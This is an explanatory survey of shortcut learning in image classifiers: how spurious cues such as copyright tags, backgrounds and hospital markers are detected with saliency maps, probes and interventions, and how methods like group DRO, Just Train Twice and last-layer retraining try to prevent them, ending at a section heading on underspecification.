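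Muon, a third optimiser, which developers have recently adopted for some language models, rescales each update so that strong and weak features grow at about the same rate. This can help when the shortcut is the stronger feature, but it can hurt when the intended feature is stronger. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested the optimiser on images of digits, each with one extra pixel whose position indicated the digit. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with SGD relied on it less than the one trained with Muon, because SGD learned the digit's shape first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

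An optimiser that learns the strongest feature first therefore helps when that feature is the intended one and does harm when it is the shortcut. The comparison also made both methods look better than they would in practice, because it used each network's highest accuracy at any point in training on images without the extra pixel. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no such images and can't tell when to stop training.

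## How can a shortcut be found in a trained model?

A developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut is unlikely to have a shifted test set that would expose it. Researchers have therefore tried to find shortcuts by examining the trained model. They can map which parts of an image contributed to a decision, or check what information the model holds about a cue. But to prove that the model relies on the cue, they have to change the cue and see whether the output changes.

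### From the score back to the pixels

Some saliency maps, or heatmaps, show how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) instead used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score itself among the pixels.

The method starts at the output, where the relevance equals the score for a class such as "horse". It then works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit *j* passes its relevance R(*j*) down to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

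R(*i*) = Σ [*z*(*i*, *j*) ÷ total contribution to *j*] × R(*j*), summed over all units *j* in the layer above

Here *z*(*i*, *j*) is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, typically its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 9 has two inputs, with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 1 and 4. They contribute 2 and 4, so they receive relevances of 3 and 6. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score. Variants of the rule differ, for example, in how they treat negative contributions.

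### The horses with a copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 9,963 photographs and 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises fixed descriptions of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The network scored 81.6 out of 100 and the Fisher vector model 80.5 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above others.

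The network's map showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map showed it concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The photographs came from Flickr, and according to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

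Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the maps by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it a horse.

The model that used this famous shortcut was therefore a Fisher vector model, not a neural network. It summarises eight areas of the image separately, which Lapuschkin and colleagues think made it more likely to rely on whatever appeared in one corner. They attribute the neural network's better behaviour partly to what it had learned from ImageNet. The tag can't explain most of the Fisher vector model's success, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. In many of those, the model relied on the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition.

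### Sorting maps instead of inspecting them

Thousands of maps are too many for a person to inspect one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank them to a common size and had a program group similar ones. With this method, which they call spectral relevance analysis, a person only has to look at a few groups. The Fisher vector model's maps for horse pictures fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and similar surroundings, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide picture.

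The same analysis revealed a shortcut in the convolutional network. The network needed square images, so a program had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane images, this usually produced a plain blue band, which the network had learned to use as a cue. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

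Grouping relevance maps can therefore uncover a cue that nobody suspected. But the program compares where the relevant areas are in each image, so it works best for cues that keep appearing in the same place. A person still has to recognise what the images in a group have in common.

### The husky and the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the best-known example of a saliency map exposing a shortcut. Its method, LIME, divides an image into patches and repeatedly greys out a random selection of them. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation.

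Ribeiro and colleagues built a shortcut into a classifier that told huskies from wolves, to find out whether people would notice it. They chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a simple logistic regression that used features from an early layer of Google's Inception network, and the researchers write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". The study is popularly retold as a case of a neural network secretly learning to detect snow. Samek and Müller, for example, cite it as evidence that current deep networks distinguish the two animals mainly by snow.

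The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier was wrong about a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
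|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but the study was small and had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without them. The conditions were also favourable, because snow is easy to see and the two errors already suggested it. The study shows that people can recognise an obvious shortcut with the help of a map. It did not measure how often networks learn to detect snow when nobody has arranged the training pictures to encourage it.

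### Where, but not what

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but not which properties of those parts it used. If the map highlights an animal's flank, the network may be using the colour, the texture or the curve of the outline. The same problem arose with eye photographs, where a network could correctly rely on the optic disc but measure the wrong property of it.

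Some cues have no specific location in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label. Scanner noise in an X-ray is similar, and people can't see it even if a map highlights the right area.

### When nobody suspects the cue

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on networks with planted shortcuts. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In the training images, one class always came with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time.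 It counted as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for each of the three cues.

The tag let the researchers compare each saliency map with one that highlighted only the tag. They used a measure of visual similarity on which random images score below 0.1 and scores above 0.75 are high. The table gives the range across four kinds of saliency map.

| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
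|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Arthritis in knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Breeds of dog | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The first column shows that the maps highlight a visible cue, as long as someone tests an image containing it. The second column shows that they also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, which is more worrying. For dogs, the simplest kind of map matched the tag slightly better in the normal network (0.76) than in the one with the shortcut (0.71). None of the four kinds of map reliably revealed the blurred background.

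Adebayo and colleagues imitated a developer who doesn't suspect the tag by comparing the two networks' maps for images without it. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their figures clearly support this for only one kind of map, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other three kinds, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show that a missing tag is the reason.

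The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw a saliency map, some saw the training images that had most influenced the classifier's answer, and some saw scores for how much it used certain named concepts. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave classifiers with a shortcut a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds. The explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only those who saw the concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. The concept method requires someone to name the cue in advance.

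*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers often examine a network by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. If the probe can predict a patient's sex, the network has encoded information about sex. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image models, notes that probes can often recover such attributes. But a network can encode information without using it. Hermann and colleagues could read an object's shape from the hidden layers of networks that then classified the image by its texture.

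In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise blond hair on 10,000 celebrity photographs in which all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. They trained another on photographs in which hair colour and gender were roughly balanced. A probe predicted gender almost equally well from both networks, with an AUC of 0.982 for the first and 0.972 for the second. Yet the first network's worst-group accuracy was only about 21%, far below the second's. The probe results differed more for one type of network trained on chest X-rays, where the AUC for predicting sex was 0.877 after biased training and 0.758 after balanced training.

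To find out whether a network uses a cue, researchers can change the cue and leave everything else alone:

effect of the cue = score with the cue − score without the cue

Pasting the copyright tag onto a picture of a car showed that the tag alone could produce the answer "horse", and removing it from a horse picture showed that the answer depended on it. The marker swap in the COVID-19 study and the background swaps in ImageNet pictures also change a suspected cue and check how the output responds. The class score is more informative than the predicted label, because a network that loses one cue may still give the same answer from other evidence, but with less confidence.

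Image edits need controls because they can damage the image in other ways. Editing a network's internal activity is no more reliable. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction that encoded the attribute from their biased networks, performance did not change, so a probe may find a direction that the network does not use.

### Shortcut testing

A patient's age can't be removed from an X-ray, so Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly networks encoded it in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They added a second output that predicted age from the same internal features as the diagnosis. Training this output normally made the features encode age more strongly, and reversing its updates made them encode age less. For each dataset, the researchers trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 update strengths.

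They then measured how accurately a new classifier could predict age from each network's features, and how much the network's error rates varied with patients' age. The networks' task was to detect fluid around the lungs. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it less should treat age groups more equally. A negative correlation in the table means that they did.

| Training images | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
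|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Selected to widen the gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Selected to remove the gap | about zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

The results also confirm that encoding alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age equally well, allowing it to be predicted to within about nine years. The networks' performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age after balanced training, but by 47% after biased training.

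In another experiment, a network that recognised skin conditions encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Age seemed an obvious shortcut because acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Changing how strongly the networks encoded age had no significant effect on unfairness (correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness does not appear to be caused by a shortcut. Their conclusion is too confident, since the correlation is nearly as large as the −0.22 they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in X-rays.

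Shortcut testing also doesn't detect every reliance on age, because Brown and colleagues count the use of age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The test requires training many new networks, and its result describes how networks trained on these data behave rather than how one finished model does.

### Comparing three networks

OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, tests a network by comparing it with two others. One is trained on balanced data for the same task, and the other is trained to predict the attribute suspected of being a shortcut, such as sex. The researchers make saliency maps for all three networks, divide the images into blocks and rank the blocks by their importance to each network across the whole test set. They then calculate how closely the tested network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's, after accounting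 for the balanced network's ranking.

When the training data was strongly biased, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell to around zero on the X-rays and became negative on the photographs. OSCAR therefore distinguished networks with nearly the same probe results.

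A correlation between maps doesn't prove that the tested network uses the attribute, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons. Achara and colleagues provided stronger evidence by weakening the suspected regions inside the network and strengthening the others. Worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose from 21% to 75% in a ResNet-50, while randomly rearranged weights left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the same method raised accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and slightly lowered it in another, perhaps because the relevant signs don't have a fixed location.

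OSCAR can work even if people can't see the cue. But it needs images that line up with one another, and someone must name the attribute and have labels for it.

### Cues that spread inside the network

Changing a cue inside a network can also give a misleading result if researchers do it too late. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran each network on an original image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy, and let the network finish. They measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

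share undone = (original score − score after replacement) ÷ (original score − score of the copy)

A value of 1 means the replacement worked as well as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means it did nothing. In early layers, the replacement undid most of the effect. In 86–93% of cases, it stopped working at a later layer, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had spread to other locations.

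Wang and Lu left the cue in the original image and removed it only from its original location inside the network, so the phrase "after they are removed" in the paper's full title doesn't mean that a network retains something that was never in its input. Their result means that a weak response to a change in a late layer can't rule out a shortcut. It may also be a problem for saliency maps based on late layers, where a location no longer corresponds neatly to one part of the image. The test requires a mask of a known cue, so it can't be used to find a new one.

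### Searching without a suspect

Some methods look for shortcuts without requiring a guess at what they are. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes several that assume shortcuts are easier to learn than intended features. One trains a deliberately weak network, and another groups a network's outputs early in training. The images that such a network gets wrong may be the ones in which the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land, but they may also be blurred, mislabelled or difficult. The assumption can also be wrong, since networks sometimes use shortcuts that are no easier to learn than the intended features.

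A program can also remove fine or coarse detail from the images, one band at a time, and record how much the network's performance drops. This tests many related cues without anyone having to name them, but it can't determine whether the removed detail was a shortcut or part of the intended feature.

Methods that look for images where the cue and the label disagree fail if there are none. In the first COVID-19 collection, for example, the source matched the label in every image. Data from elsewhere can provide such images, but only if the cue relates to the label differently there, and a chest drain relates to the label in much the same way in every hospital. If a cue matches the label in every available image, no test score can show whether the model uses the cue or the intended feature. Someone then has to suspect the cue and find a way to change it.

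## Can training prevent a model from relying on a shortcut?

Developers who find a shortcut can try to train a new model that doesn't use it. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this and tested most of them on Waterbirds, so results on that dataset allow a rough comparison of the methods.

### Four groups of birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced this set of images in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed cut-out birds on pictures of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Bird and background match in 95% of the 4,795 training images, so two of the four combinations of bird and background are common and two are rare. The accuracies in the table come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

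| Group | Training images | Test accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The lowest figure in the last column is the worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy is still 97.3% because it weights each group by its share of the training images, and the two small groups make up only 5%. A rule based only on the background would score 95% on average and 0% in the worst group.

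The worst-group accuracy of standard training varies between studies. Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% after training a ResNet-50 until it fitted every training image, and later studies report up to 74.9%. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore little evidence that one method is better.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Standard training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks instead for the model whose worst group has the smallest loss:

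minimise over models θ: the largest L(θ, *g*) among all groups *g*

Here L(θ, *g*) is the average loss of model θ on the training images in group *g*. To calculate it, someone has to label the background of every training image.

The algorithm gives each group a weight *q*(*g*), and the weights add up to 1. As training proceeds, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss:

new *q*(*g*) = *q*(*g*) × e^(η × loss of *g*) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

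The next update to the network counts each group's images in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose η is 0.01 and the loss for waterbirds on land stays 2 above the loss for landbirds on land. The ratio of the waterbird group's weight to the landbird group's weight then grows by about 2% with each update, and after 100 updates it is 7.4 times what it was. Once the network improves on waterbirds on land, their loss falls and their weight grows more slowly.

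This method can fail when a large network memorises the training images. The largest group loss and the average loss are then both close to zero, so the algorithm has almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting its training images perfectly, either by making the usual penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger or by ending training after a single pass through the images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

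| Training of ResNet-50 | Standard loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fits every image | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| One pass through the images | 6.7 | 86.0 |

A network regularised so that it can't fit every training image has to get some wrong. Standard training concentrates these errors in the small groups, which hardly affect the average, but group DRO does not. The regularisation therefore helps group DRO and badly harms standard training. Without it, group DRO was already 17 points better than standard training on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues' statement that group DRO brought no improvement without regularisation is therefore true of the photographs but not of Waterbirds.

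Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. After a search over all these settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for standard training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

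Much of the gain doesn't require the new algorithm. A network that simply saw images from all four groups equally often reached 88.0%.

### Training twice

Just Train Twice doesn't need background labels for the training images. Liu and colleagues trained a network for a limited time, collected the training images it got wrong, and trained a second network in which those images each counted many times. The second network reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group and 93.3% on average.

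The method assumes that the first network's mistakes are mostly images where the shortcut fails, which was only partly true. The mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but judging by the published ratios, over half of all the mistakes were waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut. Liu and colleagues think the network got these wrong because waterbirds are rare in the training set. When they left the waterbirds on water out of the second stage, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so the method seems to work partly by correcting the shortage of waterbirds.

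Someone still has to label some backgrounds, because Liu and colleagues chose the training time and other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. A small number of labels can be enough, since worst-group accuracy reached 86.9% with 119 validation images.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies a waterbird in a forest may still have learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by giving networks images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

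| Training images | Tested with land and water backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94 |
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The networks in the first two rows recognised the birds almost perfectly once the misleading background was gone. The network in the last row had no background to learn from in this training, yet it scored only 75.2% on birds with backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy can therefore also be low without any shortcut, because unfamiliar scenery interferes with recognition.

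Kirichenko and colleagues then took a network with standard training and replaced only its last layer, training the new one on validation images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO, and average accuracy was 94.2%.

Training the new layer takes very few images. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 133 waterbirds on water and 133 on land in the validation set, so a selection balanced across the four groups contains about 530 images. But the 133 waterbirds on land are more than twice the number in the whole training set. Group DRO used them only to choose settings, so the comparison favours last-layer retraining.

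The result implies that the network had learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight. This fits the earlier finding that networks encode an object's shape even when they classify by texture. However, the network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it may have learned to recognise them there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a simple cue in the top half and the intended feature in the bottom half. The researchers could usually recover the intended feature from the hidden layers, but not when the cue always matched the label and was much simpler than the intended feature.

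*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a clearer counterexample. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, such as a coloured border, each matching the label 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with randomised cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on such pictures gave 71.3%. The original network had apparently not learned the animals' features well enough for a new last layer to use them.

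Retraining only the last layer of a network partly reduces texture bias. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 21% to 34%, far short of the 81% reached by training the whole network on those images.

### The methods side by side

Alavi reran several methods on Waterbirds under the same conditions. The table compares their worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with the figures from the original studies.

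| Method | Images that need background labels | Original study | Alavi's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | – | 74.1 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7 | 80.6 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Exact background swaps | none | – | 94.0 |
| Computer-generated edits | none | – | 80.0 |

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both did about five or six points worse in the rerun. This may be partly because Alavi used the network from the end of training for every method, while these two methods depend on stopping training at the right moment.

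The last two rows show Alavi's own method, which changes the backgrounds of the training images so that the background no longer predicts the label. The backgrounds can be swapped exactly only because Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds. For ordinary photographs, a program has to find the background and repaint it, and in Alavi's tests only 14–43% of the repainted images ended up with a different kind of background. Even with exact swaps, the method scored only about one point higher than last-layer retraining did in 2022.

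### Learning from several environments

The methods above divide images by label and cue, but another family requires only a record of where each image came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with pictures of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between grass and cows differs between the two countries, but a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both.

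If camels stand on sand equally often and both animals are equally common, green scenery favours "cow" by 4 to 1 in the first country and by 9 to 1 in the second. The best weight for the scenery is the logarithm of these odds, 1.39 in one country and 2.20 in the other. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best weights are the same everywhere. In its practical form, it minimises

Σ [error(*e*) + λ × slope(*e*)²], summed over all environments *e*

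The slope measures how fast the error in an environment would change if we multiplied all of the network's scores by a number slightly above or below 1. It is zero when making the scores stronger or weaker would not reduce the error in that environment, and λ sets how much weight the slope gets relative to accuracy. The method can't help if 90% of the cows stand on grass in both countries, because grass then appears to be as reliable a cue as shape.

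Feature disentanglement is meant to separate the intended feature from the cue in a network's internal representation, so that developers can discard the part with the cue. Domain-adversarial training is intended to make a network's features look alike in every environment, so that they don't reveal where an image came from. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the intended feature can also differ between environments. If one hospital has sicker patients, for example, signs of disease are more common in its X-rays, and removing information that identifies the hospital may also remove some of those signs from the network's features.

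*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with eight such methods on seven collections of images, each drawn from several sources. The study trained 45,900 networks, each on all sources but one, and tested them on the source left out. Every method used the same network design and received the same effort in choosing settings.

Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the image sources left out of training. The best method averaged 67.2%, domain-adversarial training 66.4% and invariant risk minimisation 66.0%. Group DRO averaged 65.5%. This doesn't contradict its success on Waterbirds, because its groups there were combinations of label and cue, while here they were image sources.

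These figures apply when researchers choose the settings using images from the training sources. Under that condition, every method scored about 52% on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using images from the left-out source instead, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. Like Just Train Twice, invariant risk minimisation can work, but only if its users already have some images in which the cue is misleading.

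### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts, where Waterbirds has only one. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. City cars usually appear on streets beside objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars on rural roads beside objects such as cows. Each cue matches the label in 95% of the training images.

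The table shows how many percentage points each network's accuracy dropped when one or both cues were misleading, compared with its average accuracy on images like those in training.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
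| Group DRO with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO reduced the model's reliance on whichever cue was labeled, but the drop in accuracy caused by the other cue more than doubled. Accuracy on the hardest images, where both cues mislead, still rose from 28.4% with standard training to 39.5% when Group DRO used background labels and 40.8% when it used object labels.

Alavi's theory explains how both can happen. In a simple linear model, each cue adds to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts when it doesn't. Suppose the car contributes 1.5, and the background and the object contribute 2 each. If only the background misleads, the score is 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 1.5, and the answer is right because the object offsets the background. If the model ignores the object, the score falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong. When both cues mislead, ignoring the object raises the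 score from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another cue through training never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

A version of Waterbirds with an added watermark followed this pattern. Removing the background cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

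The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, so the model does rely on the watermark. They also report that training against texture bias strengthened this reliance. Their main evidence is that the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after this training instead of 30, a difference of three of the 50 carton images in the validation set.

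Methods that infer the groups from a network's mistakes have a further problem when there are several shortcuts, because the network learns them at different times. With one pass through the training data in its first stage, Just Train Twice reduced the accuracy loss from a misleading background in UrbanCars to 8.1 points but raised the accuracy loss from a misleading object to 13.3. With two passes, the loss was 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

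Li and colleagues reduced all three accuracy losses to below 6 points by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combining their answers. Their method requires a list of the shortcuts in advance.

### What the training images can't reveal

Most of these methods require someone to name the cue, though an approximate guess can still help. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on celebrity photographs with group DRO, using labels for lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant traits such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with standard training. But good results on a benchmark show only that a model avoids the cues the benchmark's makers planted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a model may start relying on unknown shortcuts when developers remove the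 known ones.

A correction may also fail at a new hospital. Group DRO prepares a network for any new mixture of the groups in its training data, such as a test with many more waterbirds on land, but a third hospital with a different scanner is not a mixture of the first two. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method assumes that some relationship will stay the same in new places, and nobody can test this beforehand. On the camera-trap images by Beery and colleagues, a network with standard training correctly classified 47.2% of images from locations left out of training, and the best of the eight alternative methods reached 49.3%.

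The hardest case is a cue that matches the label in every training image. Group DRO then has no images in two of its groups, and Just Train Twice has no exceptions to find. Nearly all the methods tested in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) did worse when the researchers removed the two small groups from Waterbirds. Alavi cites a proof that this limit is fundamental, because two different accounts of which feature is stable can fit the same data.

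Information from outside the training images can overcome the limit. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% when the background matched the label in every training image. Its method starts from vision-language models, which have already learned from many other pictures. Swapping backgrounds also adds information, because someone has decided that the background should not matter.

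### Collecting different images

The simplest remedy is to collect more images in which the cue and the label disagree. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, standard training on birds with evenly mixed backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, about the same as group DRO achieved with the skewed images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about benchmarks in which a network is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. Anyone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

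The difficulty of the training images matters as well as the proportions of the groups. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), networks trained on a random selection of Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. A selection with more images in which the bird and background do not match raised this to 63.7%. With the same proportions, choosing difficult images gave 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

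New images are also hard to get in some fields. Researchers can paste a duck into a forest, but they can't ask doctors to leave collapsed lungs untreated to get more X-rays of the condition without a chest drain. Collecting more images from new places without knowing which cue the model relies on can also make the model worse, as Compton and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

Collecting data and changing the training method work well together, because a few hundred images can be enough to retrain a network's last layer but are far too few to train the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues advise anyone who has labelled images of this kind to train on them instead of using them only to choose settings. Developers should still hold some back, or they will have no shifted test set to check whether the retraining worked.

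## What follows for models that learn features nobody intended?

Shortcuts in image classifiers also serve as evidence in a more general argument about machine learning:

1. Several different rules fit the training data.
2. A same-distribution test can't tell these rules apart.
3. Which rule a model learns depends on how training works, not on what its designers had in mind.
4. A good test score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the intended rule.

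### Do several rules fit equally well?

Location and shape predict the label equally well in the stars-and-moons images, but exact ties like this are unusual. In Waterbirds, for example, the background matches the bird in only 95% of the training images.

A shortcut sometimes fits the data better than the intended rule does. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles. A doctor may have marked a mole because of something the picture doesn't show, so a network that ignores the ink can't reach the best possible score. A network that uses the ink then scores higher on an ordinary test than one that follows the intended rule.

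The argument therefore doesn't need exact ties. It only needs the shortcut to score about as well as the intended rule, or better.

### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case numbers are enough to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately.

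Suppose, with made-up numbers, that infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. An infectious period (D) of 2.5 days with a transmission rate (β) of 0.6 per day fits the data, and so does a period of 20 days with a rate of 0.25. The shorter period implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the longer one about 48%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of D used in the fitting.

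"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in the same way except for the random numbers used in training. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of these images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images had no clear link to its accuracy on pixelated ones, so a developer who chose the network with the best ordinary score would not reliably get the most robust one.

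The differences between the 50 networks on pixelated images support the claim that networks with equal test scores can have learned different rules. But the networks lost an average of 56 points on these images, far more than the differences between them, so most of the failure is common to all 50. The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The experiment also doesn't show which cues each network used.

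The problem also affects medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random numbers. The networks' AUCs differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test images.

### The same data, different shortcuts

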